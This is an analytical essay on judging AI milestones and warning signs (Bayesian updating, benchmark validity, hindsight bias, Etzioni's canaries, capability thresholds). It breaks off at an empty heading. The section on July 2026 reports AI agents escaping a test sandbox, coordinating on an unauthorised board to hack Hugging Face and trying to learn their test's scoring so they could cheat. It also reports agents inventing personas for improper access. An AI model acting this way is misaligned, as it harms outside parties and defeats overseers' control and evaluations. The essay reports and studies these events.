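A survey that is already open when news breaks can better isolate the effect of that news. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Midway through, OpenAI announced o3, the model behind the ARC-AGI breakthrough. Comparing answers from before and after the announcement leaves only a few weeks for other causes to affect the forecasts. The people who replied in January may still have differed from those who replied in early December, so it would be best to ask the same people before and after.

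Researchers can also ask people in advance what would change their minds. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute described hypothetical test results to 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, and asked how likely it would then be that AI progress would more than triple in speed, so that six years' worth took two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the median probability of such an acceleration as 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI systems were assumed to do better than human researchers on month-long projects. Eighteen people are too few to represent anyone else, but their answers are on record, so researchers can check whether they still hold the same views if AI systems reach that level.

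## When it is reasonable to downgrade a test that has been passed

If someone says that only a general system could pass a test, then calls the machine that passes it unremarkable, they may be making excuses or they may have learned something. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, but one way is to treat the pass as evidence and work out how much it should have changed anyone's mind.

### A pass as evidence

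Bayes' rule describes how a new piece of evidence should change a probability. In odds form it is

odds after = odds before × (chance of a pass if the system is general) / (chance of a pass if it is narrow)

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new machine is a general system, and that a general system would pass the test 90% of the time and a narrow one only 5% of the time. A general system is then 18 times as likely to pass as a narrow one (0.90/0.05). If the machine passes, the odds that it is general rise from 1:9 to 18:9, or 2:1, a probability of about 67%.

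Then the engineers explain how the machine works, and the observer realises that a narrow system of this kind had a 60% chance of passing all along. The fraction is now 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, the odds are 1.5 to 9, and the probability is about 14%, hardly more than before the test. The observer had misjudged how hard the task was for a narrow system, and it is honest to correct that mistake.

But the observer has to base the 60% on the method. If the observer picked it because the machine won, no result could have counted as evidence. A good check is to describe the method to somebody who hasn't heard the result and ask how likely it is to work. Chess does well on this check, because Shannon had described the search in 1950, and long before 1997 most researchers expected a computer to beat the champion eventually.

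The observer can also lower the estimate without revising the 5%, by giving the machine another task. Suppose the task is easy enough that a general system would fail it only 10% of the time, while a narrow one would fail it 90% of the time. If the machine fails, the odds that it is general fall from 2:1 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. Davis made this kind of argument when he pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer "What is checkmate?"

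### What the downgrade leaves standing

The blog post *Reframing the "AI Effect"* defends the downgrade in a similar way. People thought chess required strong AI (roughly, general AI), but weak AI turned out to be enough, so chess is reclassified as a weak AI task. The post goes further and claims that this reclassification "doesn't imply anything at all about our progress" towards strong AI, which is wrong whenever a machine passes the test earlier than expected.

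Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research is progressing fast. They also think a machine has a 50% chance of passing a certain test by a certain date if progress is fast, and a 10% chance if it is slow. If a machine passes by that date, their odds of fast progress should rise fivefold, from 3:7 to 15:7, which is a probability of about 68%. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the machine is general. Go is the obvious example, since in 2014 Coulom expected a win to take about ten years and it took two.

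When a machine passes a test, people usually respond that the task must have been easier than everyone thought. That weakens the evidence for fast progress but doesn't remove it. If the chance of a pass was really 70% with fast progress and 30% with slow progress, the pass still raises the probability of fast progress from 30% to 50%. The area of progress also matters, because fast progress at board games may be weak evidence of fast progress at anything else.

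A missed date is also evidence. With the original numbers, failure to pass the test by the predicted date would lower the 30% to about 19%. Anyone who took Simon and Newell's list seriously in 1957 should have become less optimistic about the pace of research by the end of 1967, and a win thirty years late was no reason to reverse that change.

When a narrow system passes a test, it can also lower confidence in the people who chose the test. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that experts can pick tasks beyond narrow systems. If the experts are good at this, a narrow system passes their test 5% of the time, and if they aren't, 60% of the time. After a plainly narrow system passes, the observer should be only 25% sure that the experts are good judges. If the observer gives some new machine a 10% chance of being general, a pass on the experts' next test would now raise that chance to only about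 18%, compared with about 38% before.

After one claim that a task is beyond narrow systems has failed, it is reasonable to be less impressed by the second milestone than by the first, even before anyone knows how the machine reached it. But people should also doubt the next such claim, which Hofstadter didn't do with music in 1996.

### Aaronson's shell game

In September 2026 Aaronson described how he thinks sceptics avoid ever changing their minds. In his account, they say that of course AI can now do its latest feat and that nobody ever denied it, but admit in brackets, "I *did* deny it". Then they name something AI hasn't done yet and promise to reconsider their whole worldview when it does, but add, "no I won't".

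His test is to imagine reading the past few weeks' news twenty years ago, and to ask whether you would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of an AI "Singularity", a runaway acceleration of progress. He says that he would have and, with the words "No backsies", treats that answer as final.

Imagining how people would have reacted if they had received the news years earlier is a good way to catch those who have forgotten what they used to say. But it relies on their judgment from when they knew least about how machines would do these things. If Hofstadter had learned in 1979 that Deep Blue would win, he might well have concluded that the machine was intelligent enough to prefer talking about poetry. A fairer test would include an explanation of the machine's method with the news.

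Aaronson has a partial answer to this objection, because his list also includes AI agents breaking out of containment. It is harder to believe that people misjudged both hacking and mathematics for the same reason. The news he describes is strong evidence that AI has progressed much faster than sceptics expected in 2006. It is weaker evidence for his conclusion that the Singularity has already started, because that also depends on what AI can do outside mathematics and computing.

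His charge of bad faith is harder to support. He recalls what "many of us" used to say and what his most sceptical colleagues would have endorsed, but he doesn't name anyone or quote a dated statement. The people who now discount the results may therefore not be the ones who made the promise.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised an objection that applies to every milestone, even before a machine reaches it. He argued that people wrongly assume all improvements in computer intelligence lie on one continuous path to AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He compared Deep Blue to an ape climbing a tree towards the moon, an image that came from his brother Stuart, an engineer.

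In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) found that people had called Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 steps towards something much larger. She treats this first-step fallacy as one of four mistakes behind the field's repeated cycles of excitement and disappointment.

Another mistake is to assume that what people find hard is also hard for machines. People are so good at seeing, walking and talking that they don't notice how difficult these are, and so they overrate chess. A third is to use what McDermott, in 1976, called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to prove. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it understands something. Mitchell makes the same point about tests, since a system that does well on a "reading comprehension" benchmark may not comprehend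 what it reads. The fourth mistake she describes is to think that intelligence can be separated from a body and emotions.

The best reply to Dreyfus is that methods sometimes carry over to new tasks. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepts that the fallacy is real but points out that DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, which also learned Atari games, and that GPT-3 was already somewhat general. Climbing a second tree brings an ape no closer to the moon than climbing the first, but the attention method that researchers developed for language later helped to predict the shapes of proteins. Dreyfus was right that nobody should assume a continuous path, but there may still be one, and a method's success on new tasks is evidence for it.

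In the forum thread *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Eevee, 2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed with Mitchell's second point, that people misjudge which tasks are hard for machines, but said that if chess and Go turned out to be easy, "maths and physics" might be too. Another commenter, Bill Benzon, replied the following year that chess and Go are finite games, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. After the results of 2026, Ngo's guess about mathematics looks much better than Benzon's.

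Mitchell had listed "solving complex mathematical problems" among the things that are relatively easy for machines. She may have been thinking of calculation more than proofs, but if she now discounts the Riemann proof, nobody can fairly accuse her of inventing the excuse afterwards. But she also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and language models could do that within two years. Her account explains very well why people overrated chess, but it was less reliable as a guide to what would stay difficult.

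A commenter in the same thread, lukeprog, complained that sceptics such as Mitchell and Gary Marcus made qualitative arguments without putting numbers on how fast they expected AI to progress. The complaint is fair, because without a number or a date it's hard for anyone, including the sceptic, to say how surprising a result should be.

### What a benchmark can measure

Psychologists check whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that benchmarks presented as measures of general abilities lack it. The paper takes its title from a children's book about a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

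GLUE is a benchmark for "general language understanding". Its designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30, and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The nine or so remaining tasks were not based on any theory of what understanding language involves, and all were in English. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's harder successor, SuperGLUE, in January 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

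Raji and colleagues think bigger benchmarks won't solve this, because no finite collection of questions can represent everything. They would keep benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and study general ability in other ways, for instance by examining a system's errors or writing questions designed to make it fail.

Their criticism still holds. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a disputed definition of what they measured, or no definition at all. Almost half were published without any argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which tested for abilities such as evading human oversight or self-replication. A very high score on those benchmarks is therefore no evidence either way about some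 of the abilities people fear most.

How a system gets its answers can also show that a test is invalid. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a more recent essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had more often put rulers next to malignant lesions. Few people would say that thinking less of the network after learning this is moving the goalposts.

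The reply to Raji and colleagues is that passing a test can be evidence of general ability without proving it. No exam for people covers everything either. When Raji and colleagues were writing, developers usually adjusted a model to each benchmark separately, but a language model now takes hundreds of unrelated tests without such adjustment. If a general system is three times as likely as a narrow one to pass each of two tests, passing one raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to 25%, and passing both raises it to 50%.

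That calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the model passed both because it had seen the answers in training, the second pass adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 25%, or drop below that once the leak is discovered. Passing many different tests therefore does count in favour of language models, but by less than it would if the tests were independent.

### The position of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan

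One can accept the test results and still reject the conclusions people draw from them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to ask which parts of that delay are avoidable, whereas others either assume superintelligence will remove it or accept it as permanent.

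They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. Their first evaluations tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers the agents produced.

In April 2025, before that year's gold-medal scores at the Olympiad, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, so they did not adopt this view to explain the scores away. They also plan to repeat the research evaluations regularly with better models, so they have named a kind of result that could count against them.

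*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but readers' motives don't affect whether the essay is right. A better objection is that the chasm could close. A rejected paper shows what agents could do when they wrote it, and models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from very low in July 2026 to high by September. Slow institutions would also delay progress less if AI got good at improving AI, because a company can do much of that work without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Kapoor and colleagues are testing that possibility because they take it seriously.

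### How far hindsight bias applies

Part of Aaronson's complaint is that people misremember what they used to think, which psychologists have studied for fifty years. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as believing that an event is more predictable after learning of it than before, and counts more than 800 papers on the subject.

Researchers measure hindsight bias in two main ways. In a memory experiment, a Go fan might give Lee Sedol an 80% chance of winning before the match and, after he loses, recall having said 65%. In the other design, only one of two groups knows who won, but both estimate each player's chances as if they didn't know. If the group that knows gives the actual result a higher chance than the other group does, its members have failed to set their knowledge aside.

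Thinking an event more likely after it happens is not always a mistake. In one of the original studies, Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Four draws, with each ball put back, produce two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the fifth is 50%. If the fifth is blue, the estimate for the next draw should rise (to 4/7, or 57%, if every mixture was equally likely at the start). Hindsight bias would be claiming that you had said 57% before the fifth draw. Roese and Vohs similarly say that it is fine to use what you have learned for present and future decisions, but unfair to judge earlier people as though they had known it. Someone can therefore downgrade chess as a test without claiming that researchers were foolish to choose it in 1957.

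Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when an outcome has a simple causal explanation, and that even a surprising outcome can produce it once people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Alpha-beta search is such an explanation for a machine's victory at chess. Learning about it gives people a good reason to think less of the victory, but probably also makes the victory feel more predictable than it was. Roese and Vohs also report that considering other possible causes reduces the bias.

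The evidence is less solid than 800 papers might suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiment. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the database records the other two as failures. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of a related 1977 study, with 608 participants and a moderate average effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

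The parts of hindsight bias don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their own expectations shifted towards what had happened, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. So a person can misremember a forecast and still be truly surprised by the outcome.

No experiment seems to have tested hindsight bias about an AI milestone. The bias could explain why someone says that nobody ever doubted machines would win at Go, but not why someone says that winning at Go takes no intelligence, which is a judgement about what the test means. It can mislead people alarmed by AI as easily as sceptics, as Häggström's misremembered blog post about the Riemann hypothesis suggests.

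*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns in its abstract that seeing the past as unsurprising can lead to many surprises later. People who remember expecting each milestone have no reason to allow for more uncertainty when they forecast the next one.

### The seven cases compared

In the table, "general" means that the method or model works on many kinds of task. The verdict is on whether people were right to treat passing the test as weaker evidence of general AI than earlier claims had implied.

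| Case | Claim made in advance | Same people afterwards? | Method | Verdict on the downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone (Hofstadter) | Yes, Hofstadter; otherwise mostly different people | Narrow | Reasonable |
| *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Hardly any about general AI | Mostly different people | Narrow, though adaptable to other factual questions | Reasonable, but there was little to downgrade |
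| Go, 2016 | A win would be a sign of AI becoming as good as "the real thing" (New York Times) | Mostly different people | Narrow program, more general way of learning | Reasonable for the program, but not as a denial of fast progress |
| Turing test, 2014 | A pass would be a sign of thinking or of general AI | Critics had objected beforehand; nobody followed up the believers | Narrow script | Reasonable |
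| Turing test, 2025 | Same | Same | General model with a persona | Reasonable as to thinking, but not as to passing for human |
| Protein structure, 2020 | Hardly any about general AI | No before-and-after evidence | Narrow program, partly general methods | Nothing to downgrade |
| Exams and benchmarks, since 2020 | Mixed; Chollet did not treat a pass as proof of general AI | Yes, Steinhardt and Chollet, who were mostly consistent | General models, sometimes helped by leaked answers | Reasonable for single scores, less so for their breadth |
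| Mathematics, 2025–26 | An AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would be alarming (Sutherland) | Few; Aaronson became more alarmed | General models, on work a computer can check | Only partly reasonable |

The downgrade was easiest to justify for chess, where the method was public and useless for anything else. By 2026 critics could no longer say this of the systems that passed. A language model that proves theorems can also write software and hold a conversation, so critics have to argue instead that it does well mainly where answers are easy to check. They could be right, and the rejected research papers are evidence for their view. But they are conceding far more than critics who said "it only plays chess" did, and anyone who accepts their argument should still consider general AI more likely than before the proof.

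The mathematics milestone also came at the most surprising date, so even someone who thinks the Riemann proof shows nothing about general ability has to explain why it came so early.

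## Warning signs proposed for dangerous AI

The milestones so far were meant as signs of intelligence, except for the Riemann hypothesis, which a few people had named as an alarm. Other proposals focus on danger and are meant to identify in advance the events that should make people act. Such a warning sign is useful only if it persuades people who weren't worried before, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that no such sign will.

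### Yudkowsky's two arguments

In 2013 Yudkowsky objected to forecasts in which some event makes everyone see the truth and then support the forecaster's preferred policy. One of his examples was Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for longer lives and hoped that rejuvenating an old mouse would convince the public that people could be rejuvenated too, and lead it to demand a huge research programme. Yudkowsky expected some media fuss that would die down after a week.

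He expected the same to happen with AI. Most people would be unable to tell the latest breakthrough from Deep Blue's win or Watson's, because the press releases all looked alike. People who talked about robot overlords or human uniqueness would go on doing so. A few younger scientists might change their minds, but politicians would use the event to argue for policies they already favoured. Paul Christiano replied that informed people usually foresee a technology's big economic effects at least a few years ahead, and would probably do so with AI.

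Yudkowsky's forecast has been only moderately accurate. Researchers' estimates of the danger were about the same in 2023 as in 2016. But Americans became much more concerned about AI in 2023, and Hinton and Bengio, both older and well known, publicly changed their minds.

In 2017 Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, that there is no fire alarm for general AI. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it. In five of eight groups of three real subjects, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

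Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person acts calm and glances at the others, who look calm for the same reason. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears an alarm and knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. He argued that no AI result short of general AI could have this effect, because somebody can always say the task turned out to be easy.

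Yudkowsky didn't think experts could raise the alarm either. He gave the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. At a conference where well-known AI researchers had agreed that general AI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80–90% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

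The 2017 claim now looks half right. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction, so by then a person could express alarm without looking foolish. But the company heads and their critics disagreed about how to respond to the risk, as Yudkowsky had also predicted.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that people are waiting for an alarm, or that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky says. Grace (2021) describes a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with actors stayed put even though a real alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for someone to tell them what to do, and readily obeyed a person in a vest. Grace suspects that alarms help mainly by waking people who have seen no smoke, and by showing that somebody in authority wants them outside.

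She also questions what the 1968 experiment shows. Subjects who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They were right that there was no fire, so the experiment can't show whether groups respond too little to real danger.

According to Grace, concern usually grows in small steps. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another says yes, and a third goes to look. She thinks concern about climate change and Covid grew in roughly this way. A few scientists were worried about damage to the ozone layer before a 1976 National Academy of Sciences report supported them and several countries banned the gases responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) also began with a few people, and other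 scientists opposed them up to the Asilomar conference on its risks. Even a signal as clear as the bombing of Hiroshima had not led Japan to surrender by the time the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

These examples show that people can act without a single decisive alarm. But Grace chose risks that are famous partly because people noticed them, so the examples don't show how often people fail to act. A slow build-up of concern may also be fast enough to protect the ozone layer but too slow for AI. Grace says this process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge.

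Her most practical point is that "fire alarms are built", meaning that somebody decided beforehand how much smoke should set off the siren and what people should do when they hear it. Writing such a rule long before any fire doesn't make a person look frightened, so it avoids the embarrassment that keeps people in their seats when they see smoke. AI companies' capability thresholds are one attempt to build such an alarm.

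### Etzioni's four canaries

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed four signs that would warn that human-level AI was approaching. He called them "canaries", after the birds miners used to take underground because bad air would kill the birds before it harmed people. The blog post *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints his article with objections.

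| Canary | What Etzioni asked for | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | A machine that decides what it needs to learn and plans how, as a person does who wants to drive | Partly met |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at human level, including in unusual situations | Met in some cities |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues, across a wide range of cases | Partly met |
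| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Met |

The last warning sign is the easiest to judge. Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. Language models now handle such questions routinely, and GPT-4.5 has passed the three-party Turing test.

Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but only within areas the company has chosen. In October 2026 Microsoft reported in *Science* that its diagnostic system beat doctors on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests. That result meets much of Etzioni's third canary, though simulated cases are easier to manage than a ward full of patients.

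The first warning sign is the hardest to judge. In July 2026, AI agents spent days researching how to cheat on a test, a project nobody had given them. However, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues.

Etzioni quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni wrote that Ng was "entirely correct" until the canaries started dying. Once one died, he said, people should design off-switches and decide which red lines AI should not cross, and they would have "ample time" to do so. He did not count the full Turing test as a canary, because a pass would mean that human-level AI had already arrived.

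He does not appear to have concluded that it has arrived. In an early 2026 interview, GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he calls AI agents "power tools, but still tools". He complains that an agent can save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. The complaint is reasonable, and a self-driving car would certainly need to be reliable, but he doesn't mention the canaries or say whether any of these warning signs has appeared.

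By October, Etzioni was closer to the response he had promised. In *Etzioni on AI* (2026), he describes a debate with Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. They disagreed about whether that summer's breakout of OpenAI's agents was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

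The critic who replied on a blog had disputed Etzioni's claim that there would be ample time. If the canaries die only when human-level AI is close, the critic argued, people will have little time left, and off-switches may be much harder to design than Etzioni assumed. The critic compared his plan to funding disease control only after a local outbreak, but agreed that the first canary would probably survive another ten years.

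### Mapping what experts know

Etzioni chose his canaries by his own judgement. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to draw on many experts, in three steps:

1. Ask experts from several fields what current AI cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone.
2. Have the experts draw arrows between milestones wherever progress on one would allow progress on another.
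3. Pick as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and those that block the only route to something important.

They advise asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher knows where today's methods fail but has no special knowledge of the path to human-level AI. A psychologist can say which human abilities machines seem to lack.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried out the method using interviews with 25 experts, and drew the arrows themselves. They found three candidate canaries. One was the ability to form abstract representations with slots that different things can fill, as "x gave y to z" fits any giver, gift and receiver. The others were flexible memory and reasoning about things that are not visible, such as another person's intentions.

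Cremer and Whittlestone's map treats the first canary, or warning sign, as an ability that grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on. Models now write grammatically and prove famous theorems, so either they gained that ability without anyone announcing it, or they never needed it. It's hard to say which, because the canary was proposed without a test. Cremer and Whittlestone called the map far from definitive and wanted experts to debate and revise it.

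They also acknowledge that a good description of what AI lacks could help developers build it sooner, and that one breakthrough might lead to the next too quickly for anyone to prepare. They would still accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real one.

### The call for red lines

A red line is a limit on what AI may do or what people may use it for, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of when general AI will arrive. On 22 September 2025, more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures called on governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) announced the campaign during the United Nations General Assembly. The signatories wanted verifiable limits that governments would enforce.

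The *Global call for AI red lines* left the choice of lines to governments. According to Wikipedia, it suggested several, such as bans on designing biological weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI that impersonates people. Leaving the choice to governments probably made it easier to collect signatures from people who disagree about AI, but it postponed the argument over where each line should go.

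Ten months before a major incident, HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quoted one of the organisers, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, as saying the goal was to prevent harm, "not to react after a major incident occurs".

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be working separately in a sandbox, a closed environment for running risky software. They got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and suspected an AI agent, but didn't learn for about another week that the agents were OpenAI's, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

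OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

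The Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Anthropic blamed the break-ins on human error involving an evaluation partner. The British government's AI Security Institute found that agents in its own tests had invented online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. Inventing personas in this way is close to the impersonation that the red lines campaign had suggested banning.

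### Whether it was a warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful but limited incident that might alert people to a larger danger. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) and OpenAI both used the term for the attack on Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

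The computer scientist Cal Newport saw much less in it, arguing in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that nothing went rogue. He points out that OpenAI had built these systems to get around restrictions and hack into servers, and he blames the company's sloppiness. The Week's *Rogue AI* quotes a TechCrunch reporter who similarly called the cause a "very human mistake".

Human error explains how the agents reached the internet, but not why hundreds of them, meant to work alone, organised an attack that OpenAI had not asked for. A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents might have tried the same thing inside it. Human error and the agents' own behaviour can therefore both be part of the explanation, and people who blame only human error have a reason to fix the sandbox and continue as before.

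Long before July, people knew stories about a literal-minded servant that does what it was told in a way nobody wanted. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) compares the agents to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that pursues a trivial goal even when this harms everyone. But neither Etzioni's list nor Cremer and Whittlestone's included a breakout during a test, and the old stories didn't explain how to respond to one.

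### How people responded

Common Dreams reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach "unprecedented" and that the company said it expected such incidents to become more common. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability defined in its own rules.

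METR, which employs two of the three investigators, asked for much deeper access in future. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants outside researchers to be able to do, including running the models themselves, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. In six days on OpenAI's premises, on terms OpenAI had set, the investigators could establish much of what the agents did but not how training had made them likely to do it.

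Members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to let the federal government shut down rogue models. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit makes the old warnings legally relevant, because they are evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack like this.

Some people inside the companies spoke out, much as Yudkowsky predicted in 2013, although it isn't clear how many of them had already been worried. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen (2026) recounts both statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*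 but remains more worried about people using AI to hurt each other.

The effect on the public is uncertain. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, says that the attack and Coxon's resignation caught public attention. But protesters had already marched through San Francisco under the slogan "Stop the AI Race" on 11 July, while the agents were still at work and before the public knew about them. Most Americans said in the October poll that AI was developing too fast, but the poll can't show how many thought so in June. A survey experiment could measure the effect of the news more directly by describing the break-in to a random half of the participants and then asking all of them whether they support regulation.

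## Company capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several AI companies have tried to build the kind of alarm Grace had in mind by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Outsiders chose many of the earlier milestones, but a company that sets a capability threshold usually also builds the model, runs the test, announces the result and bears the consequences.

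### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. One of his examples was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about whether such a model is two years away or twenty can still agree on what to do if it arrives, and developers don't have to stop work now over a danger that may never appear.

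A commitment like this needs a stated capability, a test for it, a safeguard or pause that follows, and someone who decides. In the weapons example, the developer has to say how much help to a novice is too much. It might then test this by having novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with and without the model. It also needs filters that block dangerous answers, or a promise to withhold the model until those filters are ready. Because the test results will probably be unclear, the developer has to name the person who decides what they mean. If any of these parts is missing, a model can pass the threshold without anything happening.

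Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

### One threshold in its exact wording

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 includes a threshold for automating AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic will consider it met if it determines that either

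- its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times the cost; or
- there is "'dramatic acceleration' of the pace of AI progress", probably because AI is doing more of the research.

Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" before it calls an acceleration dramatic. It compares the pace with both what it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI helped much. It must also be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

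Doubling the rate of progress can require more than doubling the rate at which algorithms improve. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of progress in one would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement (3³ = 27).

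In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extends the calculation to the researchers themselves. Their research takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the speed of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Under somewhat different assumptions, she estimates that tripling the speed took four to nine times the labour at the start, and perhaps takes ten times now because the easiest improvements have been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

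The wording describes a capability without specifying a test for it. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance because its best tests kept changing. Interpreting "expect", "plausible" and "likely" requires judgement, and nobody can observe how fast progress would be without AI's help. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve the risk assessment.

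### What each version changed

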